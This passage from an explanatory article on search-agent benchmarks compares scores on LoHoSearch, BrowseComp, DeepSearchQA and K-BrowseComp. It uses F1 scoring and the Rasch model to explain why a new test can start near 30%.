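Its successful searches were also longer on LoHoSearch, with an average of 61 tool calls compared with 35 on BrowseComp, and a median of 59 compared with 26. More than half of the successful LoHoSearch searches would therefore have failed under EvoBrowseComp's limit of 40. These figures come from one model and cover only the questions it answered correctly, about one in ten on LoHoSearch.

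### DeepSearchQA

Some new search tests start with high scores. DeepSearchQA, from 2026, has 900 tasks in 17 fields, each requiring a complete list of answers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.3% on it with one agent and 92.5% with a team of agents.

These percentages are F1 scores, which give partial credit. If P is the share of the agent's listed items that are correct and R is the share of the correct items that it listed, then

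F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct list has ten items, and an agent finds nine of them and adds one wrong item, its precision, recall and F1 are all 90%. An agent that did this every time would score 90% on DeepSearchQA without ever producing a fully correct list. It would score zero if the benchmark gave credit only for perfect lists, as ORION and BrowseComp give credit only for correct single answers. Agents may therefore have more room to improve on DeepSearchQA than their scores suggest.

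### Why a new test can start near 30%

A model doesn't need to have a new kind of weakness to score 90% on one test and 35% on another. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, describes the chance of a correct answer as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the ability of the person or system taking the test and b is the difficulty of the question. As a rough illustration, treat each benchmark as if all its questions were equally hard. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's two scores then put LoHoSearch about 2.55 units above BrowseComp in difficulty. A model that scored 90% on BrowseComp would be expected to score about 41% on LoHoSearch with the same ability. The formula ignores differences between questions and between kinds of skill, but it shows how far a score can fall when only the difficulty changes.

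Test makers also have good reason to choose that difficulty, because a benchmark can't rank agents that all score near 100% or near zero. Researchers probably publish tests with scores in a useful range more often than other tests. LoHoSearch's low scores also partly reflect its difficulty filter.

*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of web browsing in Korean contexts, shows the effect within a single test. Alongside its verified questions, it has 100 synthetic ones selected partly because models failed them. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on the synthetic set, at 26%, and the strongest models all scored substantially lower there than on the verified questions, with the same software and grading. The paper calls the synthetic set a "diagnostic stress test" and excludes it from the main score. It also reports higher human accuracy on this set, which it considers consistent with questions designed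 to expose models' weaknesses.

LoHoSearch's low scores may still reflect a real weakness in agents. Its questions require an agent to compare many candidates over a long search, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed most of them even with better context management or 16 attempts. Thorough literature reviews and background checks require similar work, so an agent that can't keep track of many candidates could also do poorly on those tasks.

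The two explanations are compatible. The filter partly determines whether the best score is 35% or 60%, and the questions that agents still fail can show what they find difficult. Zhao and colleagues don't report a human score, which would help in judging how serious the weakness is. On BrowseComp and EvoBrowseComp, people given two hours per question solved fewer than a third, and the best agents now do considerably better. If people would also solve only a small share of LoHoSearch, GPT-5.5's 34.74% might already be better than most human researchers could manage.
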